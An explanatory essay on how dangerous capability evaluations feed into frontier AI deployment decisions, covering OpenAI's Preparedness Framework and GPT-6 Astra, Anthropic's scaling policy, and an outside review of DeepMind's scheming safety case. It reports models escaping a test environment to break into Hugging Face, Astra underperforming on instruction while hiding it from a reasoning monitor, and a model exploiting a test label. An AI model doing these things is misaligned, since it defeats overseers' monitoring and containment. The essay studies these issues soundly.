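# How dangerous capability evaluations should inform deployment decisions

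## From a test score to a deployment decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these evaluations on their most capable new models, and some also give early versions to outside testers. The tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. After testing, the developer must decide about deployment, which means giving people access to the model. Deployment can be external, to the public, or internal, to the company's own staff and systems.

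A test score describes the model and is one input to the deployment decision, which also depends on who will use the model, what protections surround it and how much risk is tolerable.

Developers record how they handle this in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in advance, at which the developer says it must have stronger protections. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. It usually appears on the day of release, after the company has already decided to deploy the model.

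### The main forms of test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who build evaluations at the company Pattern Labs, describe a simple case in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025). Testers give a model code with a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals a short piece of hidden text, and the model passes if it submits that text. Even here, a pass doesn't necessarily show that the model can exploit the flaw. The model may be repeating an answer from its training data, or it may have looked the answer up if it had internet access.

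That puzzle is a small agent task, in which the model gets tools and a goal, and testers score what it achieves. Question sets take even less effort to run, since the model only answers questions and a program marks them. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it, usually by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the internet. Automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Tests that involve people take longer but give better evidence about what would happen outside the test.

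Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, contains all four forms. These are some of its results on known biological weapons, beside the level Anthropic had said it would treat as notable.

| Form | What the test involved | Result | Notable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Virology questions that include images | 0.574 | 0.221, the average for human experts |
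| Agent task | Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 |
| Expert red-teaming | More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | Median of 2 or more |
| Uplift trial | Biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | 4.3 critical failures out of 18, on average | Fewer than 1.8 |

The model reached the notable level in every test except the uplift trial, which comes closest to watching a person use it. Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, and better than those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6 critical failures. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The groups were small (twelve people had Mythos Preview and six had only the internet), so the trial is weak evidence of exactly how much the model helped. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident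 whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, and applied the matching protections anyway.

Developers seldom run every test on every model. If a model scores consistently below one already judged safe, it may need no further testing. If its scores are not consistently lower, testers can identify a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, then check whether the model provides it. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish, with and without the model.

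### The chain of inference

Between a score and a decision lies a series of questions:

1. Score: what did the model achieve on the test?
2. Capability: what could it achieve with the best tools, prompts and effort?
3. Uplift: how much would that help a real person or group to cause harm?
4. Residual risk: how much risk remains once safeguards are in place?
5. Acceptability: should anyone accept that risk?
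6. Action: which of the available options should the developer choose?

A capability test produces a score, which can be used to estimate the model's capability. If the test has human participants, it also provides some evidence about uplift. Estimates of residual risk depend mostly on other evidence, and deciding whether that risk is acceptable and what to do about it also requires value judgements.

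A test score can fall well below a model's capability if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A low score is therefore reassuring only if they tried hard. On a task that asks the model to speed up a piece of code, Anthropic recorded a 190-fold speedup from Claude Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of work, so the model fell short of that mark with the standard scaffold and passed it with the experimental one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have.

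Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. Explaining uranium enrichment to someone doesn't give them centrifuges, and a state laboratory may not need the explanation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports two results. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Writing a protocol and carrying it out take different skills, so testing whether people can write one doesn't show whether they can do the laboratory work. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what much stronger models would enable the same people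 to do.

For this reason, Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to work backwards from the decision. They imagine an official who must decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack the infrastructure where they work. Evaluators should test whether the model helps these developers move undetected from one machine to another. They don't need to test whether it helps them break in from outside, because the developers already know the network from inside. An official worried about foreign hackers would need a different test.

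The next factor in the decision is the model's safeguards: filters that block dangerous exchanges, limits on access, monitoring, and security against theft of the model. Testers often remove these protections to see what the model can do, so the resulting score doesn't measure how well the protections work. Safety frameworks therefore commonly require further analysis after the developer adds safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

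*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to estimate the harm from misuse. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the expected harm with the model and without it. The paper then multiplies this difference by a number for the conditions of release, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model.

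Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals attempt some attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3 per cent adds $10 million. If limiting access to vetted users cuts exposure to a tenth of that under public access, the model adds only $1 million, although its test score is the same. The score bears mainly on P, the success rate, and success in a simulated network is only a proxy for success against a real one. Anterola and colleagues present their own values as illustrations and consider the evidence weakest for the effect of release conditions. Developers also refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. By this measure, a very capable model can look unremarkable if competitors have similar ones.

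Even with a perfect estimate of the residual risk, someone would still have to decide whether to accept it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that its protections kept the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Whether other people should bear a risk of that size, and in return for what benefit, is a value judgement, and most of the people who would be harmed are not the ones making it.

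Developers also need judgement when the evidence is uncertain. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could, but it treated the model as having crossed the threshold and switched on the safeguards. Anthropic decided that its later Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The two thresholds differ, so the companies may both have been right. But the evidence in each case also allowed the opposite decision, so the choice depended on which mistake the company thought would be worse.

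Similar findings can also lead to different deployment decisions. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive work, and said its safety framework had not required this restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do much the same across many well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this put the model at "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in the company's framework, and OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections. Much of the difference may be due to better safeguards five months later.

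### What a developer can do

The options are general release, release with safeguards, restricted access, delay, cancellation and limits on internal use. A developer can combine several of them for one model.

General release without special protections suits a model that adds little to what people can already do. If the developer also lets people download the model, the developer gives up most of its control, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features. Release with safeguards keeps the model available to everyone but blocks some uses, though filters also stop some harmless requests.

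Restricted access limits the model to chosen users. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. The same month, Anthropic released a single model under two names, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to all, with filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is open only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic therefore had to decide mainly who could use the model and with which filters, rather than simply whether it was safe to release.

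Delay gives developers time to build protections or gather evidence, and it can begin before a model exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Cancellation means abandoning the model. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company will not release a model that reaches one risk tier and will stop developing a model that reaches a higher one.

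Limits on internal use matter because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened its controls for Astra by requiring an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) before internal use, restricting the model's first period of deployment, and pausing any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. Anthropic had held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before making an early version widely available to its staff. Mills found that by November people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models entirely in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

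### A comparison from health care, and four views

Health systems face a similar problem. Health technology assessment (HTA) evaluates a drug, device or procedure to advise whether a health system should pay for it or use it. The field separates assessment, which gathers and analyses the evidence, from appraisal, which judges what to recommend based on that evidence. A trial may show that a drug shrinks tumours without showing how long patients will live, whether older patients will benefit, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The appraisal committee must still make a recommendation, and much of its evidence comes from the company that makes the drug.

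Like health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, AI developers have incomplete evidence that comes largely from the maker. The comparison is imperfect because HTA mostly weighs benefits and costs for patients who will receive a treatment, whereas dangerous capability evaluations concern rare and severe harm to people who may never use the model. HTA bodies are also separate from the manufacturer, while AI developers mostly judge their own products. But HTA bodies have had to work out in practice how to get from evidence to a recommendation and how to explain that step to the people it affects.

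There are four main views on how AI developers should get from a test score to a deployment decision. The first is that they should follow capability thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. The second is that developers should weigh a written case for each decision, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The third is that they should estimate the risk itself and compare it with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that society or the company will accept. The fourth is that an outside authority should decide, because a company with a product to sell should not judge how much danger other people must live with.

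## The view that thresholds set in advance should decide

An if-then commitment is a promise that a developer makes before it knows a test result. The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer won't go further until certain protections are in place. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks define the "if" condition. On this view, the deployment decision should follow from the promise as directly as possible, leaving little to argue about once the scores come in.

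The best reason for deciding in advance is that commercial pressure makes it hard to decide well later. By the time a company tests a nearly finished model, it has spent heavily on training, customers expect a launch, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Test results are usually ambiguous enough that anyone who wants to go ahead can find a respectable reason. Suppose staff learn a week before launch that a model may help novices make a weapon. If the company has publicly promised to follow a rule, the people who want to launch must explain why it should break that promise, rather than the worried staff having to persuade everyone else to delay.

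Rules also let a company plan. Filters, monitoring and secure computing systems take time to build, and a developer that knows which ability will trigger which protection can start early. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security in June 2025, when its models were approaching its biology threshold but none had crossed it.

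A published rule also lets outsiders check whether a company followed it. If the company releases a model without the protections it promised, critics can point to the specific commitment it broke, which they couldn't do if it had made only a general promise to take safety seriously.

If-then commitments are also easier to agree on than a promise to slow down now. People who doubt that AI will ever be much use to terrorists can sign one expecting that it will never take effect, while people who expect trouble next year get a promise of protection when it comes.

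All of this depends on wording that lets testers recognise when the "if" has come true and lets outsiders see whether the company has carried out the "then".

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

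| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
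| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

When a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have tighter security, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model doing harm on its own initiative) before large-scale use inside the company. High capability in self-improvement requires only the tighter security.

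OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". But it gave examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

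OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends deployment, more testing or different conditions.

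The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The process also needs staff to do the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

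Two steps in the process rely heavily on judgment. The group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the requirements for meeting that standard as stronger than before. A commentary from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new structure but objected that the safeguards sections mostly give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment."

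Under the earlier version's simpler rule, which OpenAI has since dropped, the company would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had checked its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but came to regard this method as flawed. That criticism is fair, because a determined attacker may still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses test questions. But the replacement requires a judgement about each safeguard, which outsiders will find harder to check than a risk rating.

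The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

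Such a clause is sensible in that strict filters on one model prevent less harm if anyone can already use an equally dangerous model without protections. However, the clause also weakens the promise when competition makes it most useful, and it lets a company under pressure judge whether the conditions hold. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is the best protection against abuse. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced the release of Astra, although Anthropic already had a model with similar hacking abilities.

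Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI has no duty to announce when this changes the result.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in its third version (September 2025), has a similar structure. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels at which a model without further protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a more exploratory set covers models that might undermine human control.

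Google DeepMind differs mainly in running what it calls early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set below the capability level itself. The gap allows for progress between rounds of testing. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. If it reaches the capability level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release.

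In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself. Google released the model, planned more frequent testing and sped up its work on protections. An alert therefore gives a developer time to prepare without blocking a release.

OpenAI's equivalent is looser. The company promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it doesn't set a separate score at which that work must begin. Google DeepMind's method is better for planning, because protections are more likely to be ready when they're needed. Google DeepMind must still make the harder judgement about whether a model has reached the real threshold. It defines its cybersecurity level partly by the additional harm expected from attacks, which no test measures directly.

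### Astra reaches Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that might have reached OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

The company acted without waiting for certainty. It moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to run it). It paused work that fell short of these requirements and said it would involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing.

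The threshold was not the only reason for the caution that summer. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company had taken a week to discover the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra.

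The threshold did lead directly to one measure, the monitoring of every use of Astra with tools from 7 August. OpenAI was already monitoring training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 18 August the company still had a significant number of workloads on hold, along with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It restarted that run on 28 August.

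On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

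The most direct evidence came from long attempts to attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI let its experts supervise for safety and check results, but barred them from giving Astra ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

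OpenAI chose the stricter reading of the threshold when it could have argued for a looser one, which counts in favour of thresholds. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and these attempts covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

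OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the designation, having judged in the same announcement that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The general version refuses many requests for help with hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI planned to extend access afterwards through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

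These terms greatly affect what a user can do. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access it completed 92 per cent.

OpenAI had other evidence for its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

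Some results weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When researchers told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework calls for a safeguards case that holds up against a model's ability to undermine safeguards. The company pointed out that Astra had acted under instruction in these tests and that it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable argument for release, but a more cautious panel could have read the same results as a reason to wait.

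It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some work after 7 August and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether it should have stopped everything depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and on what safeguards a Critical standard would require, and the framework settles neither. OpenAI can reply that it had strengthened its controls before it confirmed the finding, but the framework contains no Critical standard against which outsiders could test that reply.

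OpenAI had expected to fill that gap before it had a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not be the same document. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early November, since the entries from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, *Safety*, include no new *Preparedness Framework*. So OpenAI released its first Critical model under the 2025 text.

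### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. The group argued that this would also violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

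OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

Both sides could cite OpenAI's table of cybersecurity thresholds. One column describes the risks at each level, including the risk at High that a model might get round OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column lists what OpenAI must do, which includes applying misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI read the autonomy condition in the risk column as also limiting when it must apply those safeguards.

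The watchdog's reading fits the text better. An appendix to the framework lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Low autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement. If it also exempted a model from the requirement, there would be little reason to list it.

On the watchdog's reading, OpenAI had to document its case that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, and the Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether that case was good enough, whereas OpenAI held that a finding of low autonomy was enough by itself.

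OpenAI's position makes some sense as policy. A model that loses track of its task after a few steps is less likely to break out of a secure environment, however good it is at finding flaws. But OpenAI had put long-range autonomy in a separate research category, outside the three areas with thresholds, because its account of the risk was "not yet sufficiently mature". The company was therefore relying on an exemption for which it had published no threshold.

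OpenAI seems to have kept this reading. In Astra's system card, it cites both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as reasons why its framework requires safeguards for internal use. For a Critical model, the cyber capabilities alone would have been enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with laws including California's. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. This could make it harder to base a legal complaint on a broken promise, because a company can describe the promise as voluntary and beyond what the law requires.

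### When a threshold binds

Both of OpenAI's levels allow public release only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The Critical level also sets requirements during development. This explains much of what happened with Astra. The threshold had its clearest effect inside the company, where staff could check whether a piece of work met the new security requirements and stop it if it didn't. It had less effect on the release decision, because the company had never said how much remaining risk would be too much.

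GPT-5.3-Codex raised the earlier problem of when a duty begins. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by stating the exemption beside the requirement and naming the test for autonomy. Because it hadn't, it had to interpret its own rule when it already had a model to release, and it chose the less demanding interpretation. The published text was still useful because the Midas Project could point to a particular requirement and OpenAI had to answer in public. That would have been much less likely if the company had promised only to use good judgement.

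Beneath its published thresholds, OpenAI also sets less visible ones. For each test, it chooses a cutoff score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical, and it can change the tests. For Astra, it introduced three new tests of whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology. It said the cutoffs were difficult to set, consulted 14 outside experts and called the results preliminary. Astra fell short on all three tests. On the one that involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, its best score was 0.40, and the cutoff was 0.60. OpenAI published the new cutoffs and Astra's scores in the same document, so nobody outside the company could have held it to those cutoffs beforehand.

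More exact rules would also have drawbacks. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess High cyber capability because models had become too good at them for the scores to be very informative. It dropped a biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the software that each question had only one right answer. A rule permanently tied to either kind of test would soon have given the wrong result. Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels, while OpenAI still uses them but leaves much of their application to judgement.

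Developers can keep thresholds and still update the tests, provided they publish the new tests and marks before they have the results. They can also say in advance what they will do when the evidence is unclear. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out Critical capability, but its framework did not clearly require it to. If the rewritten framework requires that response and defines adequate safeguards for a Critical model, OpenAI will have less room to decide how to handle unclear evidence and which safeguards are adequate after seeing the next model's results.

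## The view that developers should weigh a written case for each decision

OpenAI's staff still had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. On the second view, that judgement is the decision, so the developer should make it openly and in writing. Staff explain why they think it is safe enough to go ahead, and someone with the power to refuse decides whether they are right. A capability threshold can determine when staff need to write a case, but it doesn't settle what they should conclude.

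Thresholds written years ahead often fit new models badly. Anthropic has had this trouble since it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It originally planned stronger protections for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help, but by October 2024 it had decided that this level of ability didn't require them. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A list of thresholds can also leave out a danger. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability.

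Tests are least helpful when a model is close to a threshold, which is when the developer most needs an answer. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such trials end. A yes-or-no rule hides this uncertainty, whereas staff can explain in a written case how sure they are and what would change their minds.

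A written case also lets developers weigh a model's abilities together with its safeguards and benefits. A model that is good at virology may be safer behind strong filters than a weaker model without them. People might accept a small risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research, but not from one that slightly improves slide presentations.

Fixed rules can discourage honesty too. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have meant costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This was one of Anthropic's arguments for changing the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

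### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. A safety case consists of a claim about a system, an argument for the claim, supporting evidence, and the assumptions the argument depends on. The section on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) has all four parts, although Anthropic doesn't call it a safety case.

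Anthropic claims that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It didn't try to argue that its best model was too weak to help. In an earlier trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon had scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with only the internet, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and Anthropic had not repeated the trial with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It therefore relies on its protections, arguing that a non-expert would need detailed help over weeks or months, that filters block that help, and that reliable ways to defeat the filters are rare.

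As evidence, Anthropic cited a programme that pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new way around the filters. An average of more than 100 hackers had taken part each month since May 2025. They and other testers had found some methods, and Anthropic admitted that fixing them had taken longer than it hoped. But it knew of no publicly available method that worked across the whole subject.

The main assumption is that attackers need help over a long period. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. Anthropic also assumed it knew who could use the models without filters. The published list covered a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others, but did not mention contractors.

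By August, Anthropic had found 133 million contractor chats with the biological filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors had also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including an unfiltered Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody stole the model or reached customer data. The filters may have been as strong as Anthropic believed in February, but more people were using the models without them than Anthropic had allowed for in its published case.

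### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that a model's developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both to avoid detection as well as the most skilled humans can and to have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. It cited tests of both abilities, though by its argument lacking either one would be enough to prevent such harm.

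Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then independently worked out how the model could cause harm, searched the argument for gaps, and graded how well the evidence supported each claim. It also wrote three opposing cases.

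Google DeepMind's argument started from the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found this premise weak. They found no worked examples or formal analysis behind it, and they offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

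CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were accidents, while the safety case was about deliberate deception. But a scheming model could also make a single bad change, and the CrowdStrike update caused enormous damage before anyone stopped it.

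The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests, and the model might have different tools and more accumulated context when staff used it. It was also unclear which staff the case covered, since "internal deployment" could mean a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

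Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research. They read it alongside the company's safety framework and the model card, a short public document about the model, but these did not make its purpose clear. This affects how harshly to judge the case, because the reviewers applied the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, which a research exercise need not meet.

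Google DeepMind published its argument in enough detail to make these criticisms possible, and the reviewers praised it for that. But readers can't judge whether a safety case is strong enough without knowing which decision it supports. A developer that wants its safety cases to influence decisions should name the decision in each one and record who accepted the case.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

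In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, with stricter controls for more capable models. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the lists of controls for future levels as "overly rigid", along with the general promise not to proceed without adequate protections. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps this approach.

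Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

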